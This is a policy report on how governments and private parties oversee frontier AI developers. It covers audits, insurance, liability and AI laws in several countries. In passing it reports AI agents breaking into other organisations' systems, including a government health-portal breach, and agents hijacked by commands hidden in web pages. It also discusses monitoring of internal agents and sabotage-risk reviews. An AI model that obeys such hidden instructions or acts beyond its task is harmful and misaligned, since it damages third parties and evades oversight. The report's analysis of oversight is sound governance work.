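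The definition excludes an agent that was following an attacker's instructions, such as a command hidden in a web page. That makes sense for studying whether models stay within their task. But if a reporting duty used the same definition, a company would not have to report a hijacked agent that did just as much damage, unless another law required it.

SI Force has had more success with meetings. At one on 3 December, it agreed dates with the companies that signed the Accord. Officials and companies also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", Reuters reported.

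### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the legal powers that SI Force lacks. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand if a company refuses. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

FTC investigators could get internal records that would show whether a company believed its own safety claims. If a developer advertised that it monitored its agents when it knew that it often did not, the FTC could treat the claim as deception, but only if the claim was specific enough to be false.

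The FTC is much less useful for stopping a dangerous model. It would normally have to prove deception or substantial harm to consumers, which takes months. Companies usually face civil penalties only for violating a rule or an earlier order, so a first offence may end in a settlement that mostly restricts future conduct. The inquiry is still at an early stage and does not mean that a company broke the law.

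### The case for speed and secrecy

Defenders of the administration's approach point first to what the models can do. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns that these models can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with very little human help. Tom's Hardware reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. If someone discovers how to unlock such abilities in a model that anyone can use, attackers can use them throughout a month-long public consultation.

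There are also good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which attacks American officials fear most.

Limited releases give defenders time to repair their systems, provided that someone coordinates the work. The White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, for this purpose on 14 July under the June order. It depends on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. Protect Democracy notes that these protections lapsed for about six weeks in 2025 and that Congress had since extended them only for limited periods. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them.

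### The objection to unpublished rules

A government can keep the benchmark secret and still publish who is subject to review, how long the review takes and how to appeal. Protect Democracy argues that without this information, Congress cannot oversee the review, courts cannot assess it and companies left out of the trusted group cannot find out why. Investors are also affected, because an unexplained decision can change a company's value by billions of dollars.

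Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that letting officials help choose early customers could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

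This history makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but the events of June do not prove it. OpenAI also had to limit its launch, and Commerce restored Anthropic's access within three weeks. The government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, but Fable 5, unlike Sol, was already public, so the government had less time to negotiate over Fable. A published rule would let outsiders check that explanation by comparing what each model could do with how officials responded, and it would make fair decisions look less suspicious.

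In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act would partly provide such a process. If Anthropic's account of the Fable flaw is accurate, the June directive would probably have failed the act's test of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The administration could fix much of this without Congress. It could publish the framework with the classified parts removed, give companies written reasons for any restriction and set an end date for each one. Commerce could still have acted on 12 June under these rules, but officials would have had to explain themselves soon afterwards, at least to Anthropic.

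### Comparable powers elsewhere

Few other governments could do what Commerce did. Britain, Japan and Australia also control exports of sensitive technology, but export controls are useful only against companies that have something in the country to export. Britain could try to use them against Google DeepMind, but because the company is American-owned, that would quickly lead to a dispute with Washington.

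British ministers have stronger powers over ownership. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block or put conditions on takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI. They could stop a foreign company from buying a British developer, but the act gives them no general power to delay a launch by its existing owner. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 to allow the removal of the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. Ministers had to set out their reasons when they used that law, which is roughly what critics want from the White House.

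Countries that import AI can restrict its use at home. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot while the company dealt with data protection problems. The app returned about two months later. Such restrictions can protect local users and put some pressure on a developer, but they depend on finding a breach of a law written for another purpose. Privacy law would not help much against a model that complied with data protection rules but was very good at hacking hospital computer systems.

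China's government has the power most similar to the US executive's over its own developers, and a clearer legal basis for it. Since 2023, it has required many generative AI services offered to the public to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. Officials can therefore delay a launch without relying on a broad reading of export law. Their decisions are not necessarily fair or open, and Chinese companies have even less chance than American ones of challenging them in court.

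## Outside auditors, technical standards, insurance and liability

Governments that cannot inspect a developer themselves can leave some of the checking to private parties. An auditor can examine the company, a certifier can review how it manages risk, an insurer can charge it more for careless practices, and people it harms can sue. Six American companies have promised under the Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but no American statute requires an audit of a frontier developer before 2028.

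### What an auditor would look at

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal of 2026. It defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using non-public information. Testing a model can help to check some of those claims, but many concern things that a model's answers don't reveal. Halden, the invented American developer, might make these four claims.

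| Halden's claim | What a test of the model could show | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Our filters block requests for help with pathogens | How often testers get past the filters | Whether customers use the version that the testers had, and whether anyone has a version without filters |
| We monitor every agent that works inside the company | Almost nothing | Logs, past alerts and interviews with the staff who handle them |
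| Thieves would struggle to steal our weights | Almost nothing | Who can reach the storage, and how attempted break-ins went |
| We delay any model that crosses our threshold | Whether the model crosses it | Records of the release decision, and whether managers overruled the safety team |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. Halden's public chatbot may be well protected while its engineers use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. A small change to the chatbot's filters or tools can also outdate last month's finding. They therefore call for automated monitoring between audits, and for findings that lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

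Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system, with access to several versions of the model and limited internal information. The next level takes months and adds interviews across the company, records of past incidents and unredacted safety documents. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but may well miss deliberate deception. The top two levels would require years of continuous access, and nobody can yet carry them out. They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

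They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level. In May 2026 METR (2026) was more critical of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about model use, and METR objected to its sample size, questions and framing. Testing the model would not have exposed these flaws. The review was limited in that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying non-public evidence out of the report.

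Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the four companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The other two signatories of the Accord, Nvidia and xAI, did not take part.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

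An auditor's wish to be rehired can outweigh the risk of being caught filing a false report. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $2 million a year from an AI developer and hopes to keep the contract for another five years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, honesty would cost the firm an expected $4 million. Even if officials rechecked one audit in five and always spotted a false report, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make honesty more profitable.

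The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment in the state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the 473 plants in the experiment were placed under a new system. Each got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that an independent agency might recheck the work. In the second year, these auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

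The experiment introduced most of these changes together, so it can't show how well random assignment or pooled payment would work alone. It is also easier to recheck a chimney than a frontier developer, because a second inspector can measure the same pollutant, while two honest experts may disagree about whether Halden's safeguards are good enough. Rechecks would probably work best on factual questions, such as whether Halden monitored the agents it claimed to.

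Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. They favour an accreditation scheme and a body that can supervise and disqualify auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Accreditation would keep out incompetent firms, but competent firms would still want their clients to rehire them. Brundage and colleagues list industry levies, regulators and insurers as other sources of funding, but don't choose between them because there is so little evidence.

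Rotation is another remedy from accounting. American rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. Rotating AI auditors would weaken their ties to a developer, but a new team might need months to understand the developer's systems. The higher levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose also depend on a lead auditor who stays for years. Replacing individuals while keeping the firm would lose less knowledge, but the firm would keep its financial interest.

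METR avoids the conflict of interest that fees can create by refusing payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. Companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, and it still needs their permission to do further evaluations.

### Three state laws and a private promise

| Scheme | What is compulsory | What is optional | Completed audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of large developers from 2028 | The choice of auditor, within limits | None under the law |
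| California SB 813 | The state must publish criteria for approved auditors by 1 January 2028 | Whether a developer has an audit | None under the law |
| California AB 1405 | From 2029, auditors must register before they check compliance with state law | Whether a developer has an audit, unless another law requires one | None under the law |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | Who gets access, and how much | A pilot review of one risk report by SecureBio; METR's access to Anthropic dates from October 2026 |

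Of these laws, only the Illinois one requires developers to undergo an audit. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), so Halden, with revenue of $1 billion, would be covered. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

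The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill that predates the final law, sets out how the audits would work. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor could read unredacted documents, though the developer could require that this happen on its premises and could restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

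Under that text, the auditor must say whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's requirements, which include following its own safety framework. As under the Accord, the auditor does not have to judge whether the company's own rules are strict enough. The fines are also small, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act before 2028 with its preemption clause intact, the first of these audits might never take place.

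Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two California bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations, which may charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess. No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also describes the scheme as voluntary. An earlier version would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators dropped the commission, so California will approve auditors without a dedicated public body to decide how safe a model should be.

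The final text of AB 1405, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars people from auditing work for which they had material responsibility at the same company in the previous 12 months. It also bars auditors from negotiating for a job at the company during the audit. An earlier version would have made them wait a year after the audit before joining the company, but the final law lets them start as soon as the audit ends. One of the law's more useful rules requires auditors to describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they received, so that readers can tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

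Embedded evaluation is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that anyone in this role should have no other significant business with the developer. That seems a sensible minimum, because a firm whose audit fee doesn't depend on the result may still worry about losing a much larger consulting contract.

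METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more independent. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that they can publish findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may demand narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them in public. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that METR cannot access customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Excluding privileged information could leave a serious gap if a company routed its most awkward discussions through lawyers.

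Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and its level of access requires it to get approval before publishing. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

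A small team of outside auditors can be valuable if it chooses its own questions and readers don't mistake its work for a full audit. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring with a pilot review. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he is right that they can't cover everything.

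### What a certificate shows

Auditors need standards to measure a company against, and the two best-known AI standards mostly cover management. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company using it assigns responsibility for AI risks, identifies where they arise, assesses them and decides what to do about them. The framework is voluntary and has no passing score.

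ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, allows for something closer to a conventional audit because an outside body can certify that a company meets it. To be certified, the company needs an AI policy, a way to assess risks, internal audits, management reviews and a process for correcting faults. The company also defines which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept.

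Halden and a stricter rival could therefore hold the same certificate even if Halden releases models that the rival would cancel. The standard sets no limit on how much a model may help someone attack a hospital network, and a certifier does not need to measure how much help it gives. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, and the following year its models broke into three organisations during tests. The certifier may have done its job properly, since a company can follow an orderly process and still misjudge what a new model will do.

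Management standards help auditors because a company that keeps records of its risk decisions is much easier to check. California's AB 1405 may give these standards more influence, since it directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist and lists ISO and NIST among the publishers they might cite. A standard for frontier models would also need to specify required tests and a level of danger at which a company must stop.

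### How insurers could regulate developers

An insurer has a financial reason to find out how risky its customer is. Suppose an insurer covers Halden for up to $500 million and estimates a 2% chance each year of paying the full amount. It must charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If better monitoring would halve the risk, the insurer could cut the premium by $5 million, and Halden would gain by installing a system that cost $3 million a year. The insurer could also refuse to cover Halden without an audit, and neither measure requires a legislature to write a technical rule.

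It works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose Halden's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and that Halden would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but Halden's share of it is only $20 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be worth the money for society but not for Halden. Its insurer, with only $500 million at stake, would save $500,000 a year, so it would have even less reason to insist on the safeguard.

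Insurers also lack the past claims they normally use to set prices. If five developers operated for four years without a catastrophe, their combined record would cover 20 years. Assuming the risk was constant and independent, that record would be consistent, at the 95% level, with an annual risk per developer anywhere from zero to about 14%. Even good data would not solve the problem of correlated losses. A flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day, while a house fire rarely spreads to every policyholder.

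Many insurers have responded by trying to limit their exposure. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A developer without cover risks more of its own money, but it also has no insurer with a reason to inspect it.

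Brundage and colleagues think audits could bring insurers back by giving them comparable information about developers. They point to an underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff contributed to the paper. They also want governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. American law requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance but does not require frontier developers to do so.

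### What courts can do

People harmed by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary law. In a negligence claim, they generally have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. A product liability claim depends mainly on whether the product was defective, but the claimant still has to prove that the defect caused the harm.

That is often hard to prove for frontier AI. If a criminal uses Halden's model to break into a hospital, Halden can argue that the criminal caused the harm, that the hospital neglected its security, or that another model would have given the same help. The hospital may not know which model the attacker used, and Halden holds many of the records that could show this.

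Audits could make these cases easier to decide. Under SB 813, an audit to an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. A favorable report could help Halden show that it took care, but a report listing an unrepaired fault could help the hospital. Halden therefore has a reason to fix what auditors find, but also to keep the audit narrow if it suspects they will find a fault that is expensive to fix.

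Courts have so far said more about whether developers can face claims than about how careful they must be. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after the death of a 14-year-old user. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. In November 2026 California filed a case against OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. That case could test the law on frontier models more directly, but it is still at an early stage.

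Copyright law produced a much larger payment in September 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over roughly 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 per book. The authors had two advantages that victims of a cyberattack seldom have. They could identify the books, and copyright law allows fixed ranges of damages without proof of each author's loss.

Even a court that overcame these problems could not make a bankrupt developer pay for a catastrophe. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. If one of Halden's agents did $5 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, a court could add $100 million to the award. Halden would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But the judge or jury would need a credible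 estimate of that probability, and insurers have so far struggled to produce such estimates.

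## Non-binding codes and light statutes in Asia, Australia and Canada

Japan has an AI law without penalties, and South Korea has one with a maximum fine of about $22,000. Canada and Australia each dropped planned binding rules and relied instead on voluntary codes and existing law. In November 2026 the Japanese and Australian governments set out plans for enforceable duties on frontier developers, but by early December neither had introduced a bill.

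### Japan's statute without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage research and wider use of AI. Ministers thought that existing laws on crime, copyright and privacy dealt with most of the harm AI could do, and that new penalties might discourage investment.

The act places one general duty on companies, to cooperate with the government's AI policies. It doesn't define a frontier model, require any tests or set a deadline for reporting incidents. The government has to study cases of people using AI to violate others' rights, and can then give the companies involved guidance and advice. It can also provide information to the public, which might include a company's name. The most serious consequence a company is likely to face under the act is therefore bad publicity.

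Japanese officials used these soft powers in January 2026, when they asked X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month, but British and Californian authorities were also investigating it, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether, so it is unclear how much the Japanese request contributed.

The best evidence on how well the act works is the government's plan to change it. Companies can choose whether to answer an official inquiry, and the government acknowledges that some did not cooperate, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026). Without those answers, the government is poorly placed to give useful advice. There is no well-known case of officials naming a company that refused.

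Japan has also tried a "comply or explain" code, which covers training data rather than safety. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes a non-binding draft that asked developers to disclose how they collect their data. Under the approved version, a company that ignores the code may have to explain why, and the government lists companies that follow it on a public website, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nhật Bản khuyến khích công khai dữ liệu AI*. Companies can still keep trade secrets. A place on the list may appeal to a developer whose customers worry about copyright claims, but a developer with embarrassing data has little reason to seek one. The government planned to start hearing from companies only in autumn 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

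### Japan's planned penalties

On 27 November a government panel presented an outline of the reform, which ministers plan to put to parliament in 2027 after a public consultation. Infobae reports that the new duties would apply only to high-performance services that could cause widespread harm. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to tell the government about serious harm or a specific risk of it. Companies might have to check the identity of people who use models with strong hacking abilities.

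The government would first recommend a correction, and would issue an order if a company ignored the recommendation without a good reason. It could punish the company only for disobeying the order or refusing a request for information. The newspaper Nikkei put the maximum fine at 100 million yen, or about $627,000, though the official text gives no figure.

A fine of that size would enforce some duties much better than others. Answering a questionnaire costs a developer very little, so even a modest fine could persuade it to reply. But Halden, the invented American developer, would lose $300 million by delaying a model. The Japanese fine would be about 0.2% of that, so Halden would delay only if it also feared for its reputation or expected a tougher law. Officials could make the fine more effective by charging it for each day a company disobeyed.

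The outline also leaves gaps in coverage. It would cover only services with both high performance, possibly measured by training compute, and enough users in Japan to pose a risk. Services with no intended users in Japan and no other link to the country would be exempt. A prototype still in training has no users, so it would probably be exempt too. The panel has not decided whether officials should be able to inspect a company's premises.

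### South Korea's binding law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and binds frontier developers, at least formally. Developers of covered models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea, whom officials can contact and, if necessary, fine.

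Under the implementing decree, the safety duties apply only to a model that was trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, uses the most advanced technology of its time, and poses a broad and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act came into force, the ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad met all three conditions.

The claim was surprising because the research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about five times the threshold amount of compute. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the ministry may not have accepted such estimates, or it may have thought that Grok 4 failed one of the other conditions. Today's leading models have probably passed the threshold too, but none is publicly known to be subject to the duties. The second and third conditions require judgement, so a ministry that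 wants to avoid a dispute with an American company can decide that a model does not meet them.

The maximum fine is 30 million won. If a company's risk assessment is poor, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The order may matter more than the fine, since a large company would not want customers to know it had defied a safety regulator.

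For now the ministry is not collecting fines. It promised a grace period of at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest, and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death. Frederico Costa, who runs AI policy in the region for the cloud company AWS, praised this approach in a speech reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). He argued that duties work best when standards and guidance already exist, and that companies unsure of their obligations invest less.

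His argument is persuasive for a start-up that has never dealt with an AI regulator, but much weaker for frontier developers, which have legal departments, write their own safety frameworks and already report incidents in California. The government could have given small companies a year to adjust and applied the frontier duties at once. Instead, the grace period covered the whole summer of 2026, when AI agents were breaking into other organisations' systems.

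Other South Korean measures on AI risk are softer still. In August 2026 the government announced ethics principles with three core values and seven guidelines, none of them legally binding. Experts told Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, that the principles read more like a declaration of values than a set of rules. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov't barely dips toe* found that only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 directly addressed AI's harms, and that together they received about 1.4 billion won of a 9.9 trillion won AI budget. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because an official said the count for next year's budget would be higher if it included projects on safety and reliability.

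### Canada after its AI bill lapsed

Canada came closer to a general AI statute than most countries. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger privacy bill. AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left ministers to define most of them later. After ChatGPT became popular, the government proposed amendments adding duties for general-purpose models. A parliamentary committee was still studying the bill on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament, which ended the bill.

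The government chose not to reintroduce AIDA after the election that spring. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. He also argued that Canada would achieve little by regulating alone while the United States and China resisted constraints.

Without AIDA, Canada was left with a voluntary code from September 2023, which the government had meant as a stopgap until the act took effect. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risks of advanced generative AI, test how well their systems resist attack and publish information about what the systems can do. The code also says that developers of publicly available systems should have an outside audit before release, but nobody checks whether they do. The early signatories included Canadian companies such as BlackBerry, Cohere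 and Telus, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. There is no public evidence that the code changed how anyone developed a frontier model. Canada also has a safety institute, founded in 2024, which recently received another $2 million for research on cyber defence.

Recent Canadian bills deal mainly with chatbots and social media. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, an advocacy group, said the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on the details.

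Solomon has also promised a "regulator with teeth", the Canadian Digital Safety Commission. It would oversee privacy and a new social media law, and could issue binding orders and fines of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*. Solomon spoke of "billions of dollars in fines", but a company would need revenue of about $67 billion to face a fine of $2 billion. Halden, with revenue of $1 billion, would risk $30 million. These powers could make a chatbot safer for teenagers, but they would not require anyone to test a model for its ability to make weapons or attack computer networks.

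For those dangers, Canada is relying on an international body that does not yet exist. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon said the new board would evaluate models before their release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 3 December he called the need "more urgent" but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the board was certain to go ahead.

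The comparison with finance shows a weakness in the plan. The Financial Stability Board can't compel banks to act, and its recommendations have force because its members already have regulators that can. Canada has no regulator with similar powers over frontier developers. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading on AI safety, Solomon cited the chatbot proposals and a $150 million investment in AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer systems, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*. Neither would do much to help an international board enforce its findings.

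### Australia's two changes of course

In September 2024 Australian ministers proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", including testing, human oversight, record-keeping and proof of compliance. These would have applied to AI in high-risk settings and to the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers published a nearly identical list as a voluntary standard for companies to follow in the meantime.

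The Australian Government dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails in the National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe* argues that Australia already has strong laws that apply to any technology, that existing regulators know their own sectors best, and that building on those laws would be more flexible and give businesses certainty. A Treasury review had found, for example, that consumers had the same protections when they bought AI products as when they bought anything else. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had also urged it to pause the guardrails until it had looked for gaps in existing law.

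The government promised in the plan to set up an AI Safety Institute in place of the guardrails, to monitor and test models and advise regulators. It also said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. It was still relying on reviewing and adapting existing laws in April 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026).

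The breach of a government health portal in June 2026, which OpenAI disclosed three months later, was a hard test of that approach. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic conceded to the Australian parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. Consumer law and sector regulators were of little use because no one in Australia had bought the agent involved.

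The breach changed the government's policy. Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review. According to Piper Alderman, these included considering mandatory deadlines for reporting misbehaving AI and changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. When the government released the recommendations on 10 November, ministers promised binding duties on frontier companies and a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties". They also want companies to publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, which makes that part of the plan the easiest to pass.

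Australian law has not changed yet. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, and the 46 recommendations a parliamentary committee published around the start of December are not binding. A more immediate result is that the Home Affairs department has ordered government agencies to finish checking their computers by March for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

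The new plan also covers fewer organisations than the 2024 guardrails would have, so the law should be quicker to write. A hospital using AI to decide which patients to treat first could have faced mandatory duties under the old proposal, but the new duties would apply only to frontier companies.

### Singapore and India

Singapore publishes detailed guidance on AI but has no general AI law. Its 2024 framework for generative AI covers nine areas, including testing, security and incident reporting. The framework comes closest to regulating frontier models in a passage on very advanced models that could affect national security or society. It suggests that developers of these models should tell governments more and that policymakers could set risk thresholds for extra oversight, but Singapore did not set any thresholds itself. A further framework, from January 2026, advises organisations that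 deploy AI agents to limit what the agents can access and to make particular people responsible for them.

This guidance could help a bank in Singapore choose and supervise an agent, but it gives officials no way to obtain an unreleased model or find out about an accident during training. Through its work with other countries' institutes, Singapore has had more influence on testing methods than on any developer's decision to release a model.

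In March 2024 India's technology ministry took a much stricter approach, telling platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. The ministry's governance guidelines of November 2025 instead rely on existing law and voluntary measures. They recommend a national database of AI incidents and recognise loss of control as a risk, but set no capability threshold and require no tests before release.

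The Indian government has since made labels compulsory for AI-generated images and sound, so it is willing to impose duties when it sees an immediate harm. It has more leverage over developers than Singapore does, because few of them would want to lose India's many potential users. There is no public evidence so far that either country's guidance has led a frontier developer to delay or change a model.

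### China's binding rules for public services

China's binding rules apply mainly to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. A Chinese developer can therefore train a dangerous model, use it internally or release its weights abroad without the security assessment required for a domestic chatbot.

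Officials check mostly for forbidden content. A national standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. A company has to test its service on questions it should refuse, and the service passes if it refuses at least 95% of them. That threshold may be good enough for offensive text, but a model that answered one in 20 requests for help with a biological weapon would be extremely dangerous.

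Severe frontier risks are left largely to voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses and be more open about their safety work. They did not agree on thresholds at which they would stop. Zhipu later missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

These promises are harder to interpret because the Chinese government has power over its companies and can pressure them in private. A company may therefore treat a nominally voluntary commitment as an instruction, but outsiders would see little of that pressure. The public record contains no clear case of a Chinese company holding back a model because of a severe frontier risk. In 2025, CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's models were unusually easy to hijack, which suggests that strict content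 rules do not by themselves produce secure models.

### The five tests in seven countries

The table covers measures in force in early December 2026, so it leaves out the bills planned in Japan and Australia.

| Country | Coverage | Information | Verification | Power to act | Durability | Evidence of effect on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI companies in general | Whatever companies choose to answer | Official inquiries without compulsion | Advice and publicity | A statute, which ministers plan to strengthen | No clear evidence; some companies did not cooperate |
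| South Korea | Models that meet the compute threshold and two other conditions | Risk reports, once a model qualifies | The science ministry, rarely during the grace period | Corrective orders, then fines of up to 30 million won | A statute | None; no model is publicly known to be covered |
| Canada | Companies that signed the 2023 code | What signatories publish | Nobody checks compliance with the code | None under the code | Weak, since companies can leave | None |
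| Australia | No specific frontier duties | Incidents that companies choose to report | The institute can test models but has no power to demand them | General laws, which may not cover a rogue agent | Weak; policy has changed twice since 2024 | None before the breach, which OpenAI was slow to report |
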